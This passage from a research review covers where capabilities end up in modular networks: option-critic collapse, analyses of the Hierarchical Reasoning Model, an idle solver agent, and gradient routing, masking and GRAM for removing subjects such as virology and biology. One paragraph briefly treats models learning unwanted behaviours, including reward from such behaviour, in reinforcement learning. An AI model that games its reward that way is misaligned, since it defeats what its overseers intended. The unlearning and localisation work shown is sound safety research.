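*The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) trains the options, the rule for stopping them and the policy that chooses between them, all from the final reward. In a pinball game with four options, successful runs used all four, and one of them consistently took control near the goal. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) lists problems that later researchers found: options can shrink to single actions, become near-copies of each other, or leave one option to do the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous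 Mobile Robots* (2025) explains that a system with single-action options or one endless option is just ordinary reinforcement learning.

An option that never ends resembles collapse in gated networks, but it may also be an efficient solution. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) proposes an objective that rewards making few decisions. With a single task, the best result is one option that solves it. Learning parts that several tasks share is useful only when there are more tasks than options.

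Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, trace single-step options to the learning rule. Option-critic adjusts the chance of stopping option o in state s according to

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′)

where Q is the estimated future reward and the maximum is over all options. Since the maximum includes o itself, A is never above zero. The update can therefore raise the chance of stopping but never lower it.

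They also examined why option-critic performs better with more options, which people had taken as evidence that longer-lasting skills help. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. They compared the learned stopping rule with one that stops every option after a single step, so that no option can contain a longer skill. A third set of agents also stopped after every step but took 10% of their actions at random during training. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal, with runs cut off at 1,000:

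| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping after every step | Stopping after every step, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns are nearly identical, so the improvement didn't come from options that last longer. Without random actions, an option locked onto whichever action first looked good in a state and then stopped learning there. In one version of the task, a typical option had locked onto a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether there was one option or eight. But the extra options worked as backups for one another, so with eight, every option was wrong in only 4% of states. Once the agent explored properly, one option was enough, and adding more made the agent perform worse.

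A reader who saw only the second column could easily conclude that the options had divided the task into skills. Liu and Jing's exact measurements come from a grid of 104 cells, so they may not carry over to tasks that need long plans. But more exploration also let one option perform far better in two continuous versions with neural networks.

### A planner and a worker in one network

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, assigned slow, abstract planning to a high-level module and fast, detailed computation to a low-level one. The modules have the same architecture and size and differ only in their connections and timing. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates once, and the answer comes from the high-level state. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, the model did well on difficult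 Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that each require inferring a new rule.

Wang and colleagues measured how many directions each module's activity varies in, as evidence that the modules had taken on different roles. After training on Sudoku, the figure was about 90 for the high-level module and 30 for the low-level one, compared with 41 and 42 in an untrained network. Training made the modules different, but activity that varies in more directions isn't necessarily planning, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

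In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested what HRM's two modules contribute by replacing both with an ordinary transformer of the same size and keeping the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original, although it used less computation. Most of the performance came from an outer loop that feeds the model's result back in for refinement. Adding a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes doubled the one-pass score.

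Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and doubled the number of layers in the low-level one. The results were similar or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) explains the two states more simply, with the high-level state as the current draft of the answer and the low-level state as working memory for improving it. The two jobs did not need separate modules. In her smaller model, one network updates both states, and it solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus. A version with a separate network for each state had twice as many parameters and solved 82.4%.

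Even the roles of draft and working memory depend on the puzzle. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that freezing a trained model's high-level state after the first step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. On mazes, they replaced one state at a time with the state from a different maze. Replacing the low-level state from the fourth step on reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The partly finished solution therefore seems to be mainly in the high-level state for Sudoku and in the low-level state for mazes.

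*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) disturbed the activity at one position in the puzzle and measured how far the effect travelled. In both models and all three kinds of puzzle, effects within the high-level state were at least as local as those within the low-level state. If the high-level module were an abstract planner, one might instead expect its activity to spread information widely across the puzzle.

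Having two states can still be useful. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, argue that the separate answer state prevents overfitting because it changes slowly and results reach the output only through it. They built a model with a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and computed the output from only the slow ones. With the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, it beat the two-state model by 3.8 points on Sudoku. The benefit of the original design may therefore have come from passing results to the output through slowly changing values, which doesn't require a planner.

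### The agent that stops contributing

Researchers have also given the roles of planner and solver to language models that take turns writing. In *ReMA* (2025), a "meta-thinking" agent plans and gives instructions, and a "reasoning" agent carries them out. Reinforcement learning trains both on whether the final answer is right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the solver often became idle, leaving its turns blank or repeating the planner's text, while the planner did nearly all the reasoning. To measure an agent's influence, they hid one of its turns from the model's attention and recorded how much the probabilities for the next turn changed. The solver's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

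Both agents are the same network with different prompts, so they aren't modules with their own parameters. This makes the result more informative about training, because greater size or better initial weights can't explain the planner's advantage.

When two agents share a reward, one can leave its work to the other. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that both agents receive the same learning signal even when one contributes little. If the planner solves the problem and the solver copies the answer, training reinforces the copying too.

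Zhang and colleagues found a further cause in the training formula, which divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If two runs continue from the same point and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn in the shorter run counts three times as much (1/2 versus 1/6). Early in training, runs with an idle agent had fewer turns, so this weighting favored them.

But this explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that the formula also penalises short failed runs less, but dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty larger. The bias should therefore favour idleness only if short runs succeed often enough to outweigh the larger penalties.

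Their remedy removes the division by T and adds two rewards. One is for turns that influence what comes next, averaged over similar turns in other runs to make the estimate more stable. The other lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this makes a correct final answer more likely. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

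| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and solver, prompted but not trained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Planner and solver, trained as in *ReMA* | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Planner and solver, trained with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Two agents did worse than one with ordinary joint training, but they did better with the remedy, and the solver's influence grew during training. Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the remedy from the smaller model and reported average scores on four of the tests. The average was 50.0 with the full remedy, 45.0 when they kept the division by T, 43.6 without the reward for influence and 47.2 without restarts. Correcting the formula alone was therefore not enough. The gain from restarts may have little to do with idleness, since a single agent could also benefit from discarding its mistakes.

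A confident error can change what the other agent writes, so an influential turn isn't necessarily useful. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* instead gives each agent credit for how much worse the final result would be without its contribution. If the system succeeds 80% of the time with the solver and 60% without it, the solver's credit is 0.2. Redundancy can make this measure misleading, as it can when ablating one module at a time, because two agents that could each solve the problem alone would both get zero credit.

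## Can a designer decide in advance where a capability will sit?

Giving a module a name and suitable inputs often fails to determine what it learns to do, but designers can also intervene in training itself. Such interventions provide the best evidence about causes, because if two networks differ in only one factor and a capability ends up in different places, that factor helps determine its location. Giving one task a head start changed which skills shared a module in Gasser's networks, a penalty on size moved tokens to smaller experts, and reducing the links between two modules made them specialise. Training still determined which module acquired a capability in those experiments, but newer methods let the designer choose the module.

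### Choosing which parameters may learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let chosen data update only chosen parameters. The whole network still computes the output for every example. The difference comes when training works out how to change each parameter. At that point a mask multiplies the gradient, and a 1 lets it through while a 0 blocks it:

```
for each batch (inputs, answers, group):
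    h = encoder(inputs)
    m = mask[group]                  # 1 = may learn, 0 = may not
    h = m * h + (1 - m) * stop_gradient(h)
    loss = error(decoder(h), answers)
    change all parameters to reduce the loss
```

The function stop_gradient returns its input unchanged, but no gradient passes through it. Since the mask m and 1 − m add up to 1, h keeps its value. Only the entries of h where m is 1 pass a gradient back to the encoder.

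The clearest experiment used an autoencoder for handwritten digits, whose encoder turns each picture into 32 numbers. Digits 0–4 could train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and digits 5–9 only through the other 16. To check the result, Cloud and colleagues trained an extra decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone, without letting it change the encoder. The table shows this decoder's average error (lower is better):

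| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, digits 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, one main decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With both routing and penalties, the second half of the 32 numbers described the digits 5–9 well, while the extra decoder produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Neither routing nor the penalties were enough alone. One penalty was on the absolute size of the numbers and the other was on correlations between the two halves. The size penalty mattered more.

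The third row shows why routing alone is not enough. An encoder that has learned only from 5–9 can still describe 0–4, presumably because all digits share similar strokes. Blocking a gradient therefore stops the second half from learning about a 3 but doesn't stop it from responding to one. The size penalty suppresses that response. It applies to all 32 numbers for every digit, and when the input is a 3, the second half gets no reconstruction gradient to oppose it, so its activity shrinks.

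Cloud and colleagues used the same method to divide an image classifier's features between two groups of 50 classes. This worked too, but accuracy fell considerably, and their checks suggest that routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

They compare choosing masks to choosing an architecture, and advise designers to run small experiments first. The designated part needs enough capacity for the task. The intended division should also fit the network's tendencies, or enforcing it may take strong penalties, as with the digits. If the designer plans to delete the part later, training should prepare the rest of the network to work without it.

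### Why unlabelled data can end up in the same place

A designer can rarely label every relevant example. Cloud and colleagues found that the network also came to use the designated part for related data that nobody had routed there, an effect they call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

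The proposed explanation is that labelled examples create useful features in the designated part, and these features also help predict related examples that have no labels. The rest of the network would then have less error to learn from, so it wouldn't learn the same features.

This is the feedback that enlarges an early lead, and a simple calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose each part detects a feature with strength u and uses it with strength v, so that it contributes u·v to the output. An unlabelled example with error e changes that contribution by about

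η · e · (u² + v²)

where η is the step size. If labelled examples have raised both strengths to 0.5 in the designated part, while both are 0.05 elsewhere, the bracket is 0.5 in one case and 0.005 in the other. The designated part learns 100 times as much from the example, although no mask applies to it.

Absorption requires both parts to be active on the same example. Cloud and colleagues checked this by comparing routing with DEMix, an earlier design that gives each labelled domain its own expert and runs only that expert. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. For routing, they added 64 neurons to each of five layers, sent the forest stories' updates to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more knowledge of forests than filtering (retraining without the labelled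 forest stories). DEMix failed in that situation because its general expert couldn't use the forest expert's features and learned its own from the unlabelled stories. Deleting the forest expert then improved predictions on forest stories.

The comparison with filtering is imperfect because the method combined placement with deliberate unlearning. For the most typical forest words, the mask on the original neurons was −0.75 rather than 0, so training pushed those neurons to predict the words worse. Predictions on other stories also got worse as the researchers routed more data. Routing did make the model depend on the extra neurons, though, since deleting them from a control network without routing hardly changed that network.

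A designated part can also learn capabilities it was not meant to hold, as happened in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. After brief retraining on general text and two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on general text. The neurons had held some virology knowledge that was hard to recover, along with general skills that the network could quickly relearn elsewhere.

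### Removing biology from a small language model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version in Anthropic's fellowship programme, called selective gradient masking. The original method masks the gradients of activities, which also disturbs the updates of earlier layers and still lets some parameters outside the designated part learn from the target data. The new version computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It treats three kinds of data differently:

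| Data | Parts that compute the output | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Designated part only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the designated part | All except the designated part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work alone.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the designated heads and neurons, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million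 parameters. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Neither filter could remove all of it, since even a history article can contain some biology. The table converts losses into compute, so a penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less training.

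| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Retraining steps to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 350 |

The penalties are negative where filtered models used the saved training steps on other subjects. The last column shows how long it took to restore biology ability by training the whole network on a mixture of biology and other text. This took only 50 steps after RMU, a method that makes a finished model unlearn a subject, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. It took as long after gradient masking as after strict filtering. The masked model's weaker general ability might have slowed relearning, but in a comparison with filtered models of equal general ability, it still took about as long to relearn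 biology as the weakly filtered model.

But the 99% penalty doesn't mean that biology had moved into the designated part, because the complete model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion. The small designated part had learned little, and the rest of the model could not learn from the labelled articles. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the part and let biology articles train some shared parameters, the penalty before deletion fell to 30% while the penalty after deletion was still 88%, which is much better evidence that the skill was located where the designer wanted it.

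Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly by measuring updates from Spanish text without masks. Relative to their size, the designated parameters changed more than the others, as the theory predicts. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

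### One removable module per subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. A virology text passes through both the shared network and the virology module. The text always trains the module but trains the shared network only sometimes (half the time in the main experiment). General text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module too, so that the shared network learns to work with or without each one.

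The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and tested the removal of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules from one trained model gave about the same results as training five separate models on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. Deletion also withstood retraining on roughly half a million tokens of the removed subject about as well as filtering did. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each.

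With complete labels, a simpler method did as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. This gives the general skills an extreme head start, since their training finishes before the specialised training begins. GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly when half of the labels were missing. With a subject's module deleted, it did as well on that subject as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and the adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's four modules also worked together when all were on, while switching on several adapters at once made predictions worse.

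Roland and colleagues attribute the result with missing labels to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about it. Ward, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised training, and used routing to confine unwanted behaviour to a removable part. In their main reinforcement-learning test, deleting the part almost eliminated the behaviour, whereas without routing about 22% of attempts still showed it after the same deletion. But their smaller exploratory experiments did not show the clear difference in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Other mechanisms can also protect the main network. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model that already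 gets its reward from one unwanted behaviour gains less from discovering another.

Most tests of missing labels removed labels at random, which favours absorption because the unlabelled examples resemble the labelled ones. Real classifiers tend to miss unusual examples. Ward and colleagues used detectors that consistently missed certain kinds of examples, and routing often still worked, but they warn that it fails if what the removable part learns from detected cases doesn't generalize to the missed ones.

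A designer can also define much narrower units to remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each source document its own random selection from a pool of removable neurons. It reports that switching off an article's neurons largely removed facts found only in that article and left facts shared by several articles intact. Anthropic describes its GRAM results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

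### One pool of experts per document

These methods need at least some labels, but the mixture-of-experts language model in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) needs only the boundaries between documents. During training, the router must choose experts for all tokens in a document from one shared pool, though different documents can have different pools.

In each layer, the router first gives every token a probability for each expert, as usual. Training averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. Here is a made-up example with four experts and a pool of two:

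| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 3. The router would have sent token 3 to expert 4 but has to send it to expert 3. An expert that handled only words like "the" would have to be in nearly every document's pool, which the load-balancing loss discourages. An expert that helps with many aspects of medical text can be useful in the pools for medical documents and absent from the others.

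EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one that processes every token. The pool size varied at random between documents, from 8 to 127, so that the model would work with subsets of experts of any size. Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens each, and grouped tokens by how each model routed them. The standard model's groups were mostly kinds of word, such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's were subjects, such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and music.

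To test whether the groups could work alone, they kept only the experts that a small sample of questions from a subject used most, and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

These figures are averages over subjects in two sets of exam questions. On MMLU, where both complete models score about 42%, a 15-point loss leaves accuracy just above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the gap may arise because EMO, unlike the standard model, was trained to work with small pools of experts. That can't explain all of it, because accuracy quickly fell to chance when the subsets were chosen at random.

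The complete EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard model on most tests. It scored 12.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 13.9%, and 57.9 on a group of tests that require written answers, compared with 59.7. On MMLU it scored slightly higher, at 42.8% to 42.4%.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the load balancing. Computing the balancing loss over only a few documents at a time pushed each document's tokens towards many experts, which conflicted with the shared pool and made training unstable. They therefore balanced expert use over a much larger set of documents. This supports the argument that balancing within small batches hinders experts from specializing by subject. But the standard model seems to have used the wider balancing as well, and its experts still specialized by kind of word, so wider balancing was evidently not enough to produce specialization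 by subject.

### Protecting a skill that is already there

Gradient blocking can also keep an existing skill where it is. Many robot models combine a pretrained vision-language model with a smaller action module, which turns the larger model's activity into precise movements. The action module's weights are random at first, so the gradients it passes back early in training can damage the larger model's existing skills.

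*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) therefore blocks the gradient between them. The action module still receives all the information it needs because the block leaves the computed values unchanged, as *FineART* (2026) shows for its own version. The 2025 paper also requires the vision-language model to learn to predict actions itself, as tokens in its text output, because otherwise nothing would teach it which details of a scene matter for movement.

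*Wiring Matters* (2026) measures what can happen when the gradient isn't blocked, though its extra module is different and predicts where and how a robot can act on objects. The average score was 96.2 with the gradient blocked and 85.5 without the block, which is 7.6 points below the same model with no extra module. Without the block, the robot could still handle the objects but was worse at identifying which one an instruction referred to. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a similar loss in a laboratory robot, which followed language less well and had more trouble locating rare instruments.

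Blocking isn't always the best choice. The full model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) lets the action module train the vision-language model, and uses blocking only in a comparison version. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper never tested blocking without the action tokens, so the benefits could come from blocking, the tokens, or the combination. It also notes that training all of a model's parameters on a narrow set of robot data can erode older skills regardless of the route the gradients take.

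### Which lever is worth using?

A designer can control which parameters receive a gradient, which data a part sees, or which parts may work together:

| Lever | What the designer needs | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the gradient | Labels for some of the data | About 5% of training compute on general knowledge in the biology test, and more on related subjects | The designated part may learn too little |
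| Who sees the data | Labels for nearly all of it | With filtering, one training run per combination of skills | Missed examples teach the skill to the rest |
| Who may work together | Document boundaries | Up to about two points on some tests | Training decides which experts get which subject |

If the labels are complete, controlling the data is the most dependable choice, and adapters on a frozen model avoid most of the computation needed for repeated training. Routing is better when labels are missing and the skill must be removable. EMO's approach suits a designer who wants usable groups of experts but doesn't mind which experts form them. The evidence that it can remove a skill is weaker. The tests show that a subject's experts are nearly sufficient for that subject, but removal requires that the other experts can't handle the subject without them. Wang and colleagues mention removal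 only as a future possibility.

Keeping experts specialised can require controlling both which expert learns and how much each contributes to decisions. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent with two experts to reach one kind of square in a grid and avoid another. They routed updates according to which square the agent had reached, and trained a gate to choose the matching expert. With routing but a gate that always mixed the experts equally, the experts specialised early and then gradually lost their specialisation. With a learned gate but no routing, the experts did not specialise reliably.

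None of these methods can cleanly separate two skills that need the same computation. In Cloud and colleagues' example, a security researcher and a hacker rely on many of the same abilities. Confining those abilities to one module makes them easier to remove, but removing them makes them unavailable for security research as well as hacking.
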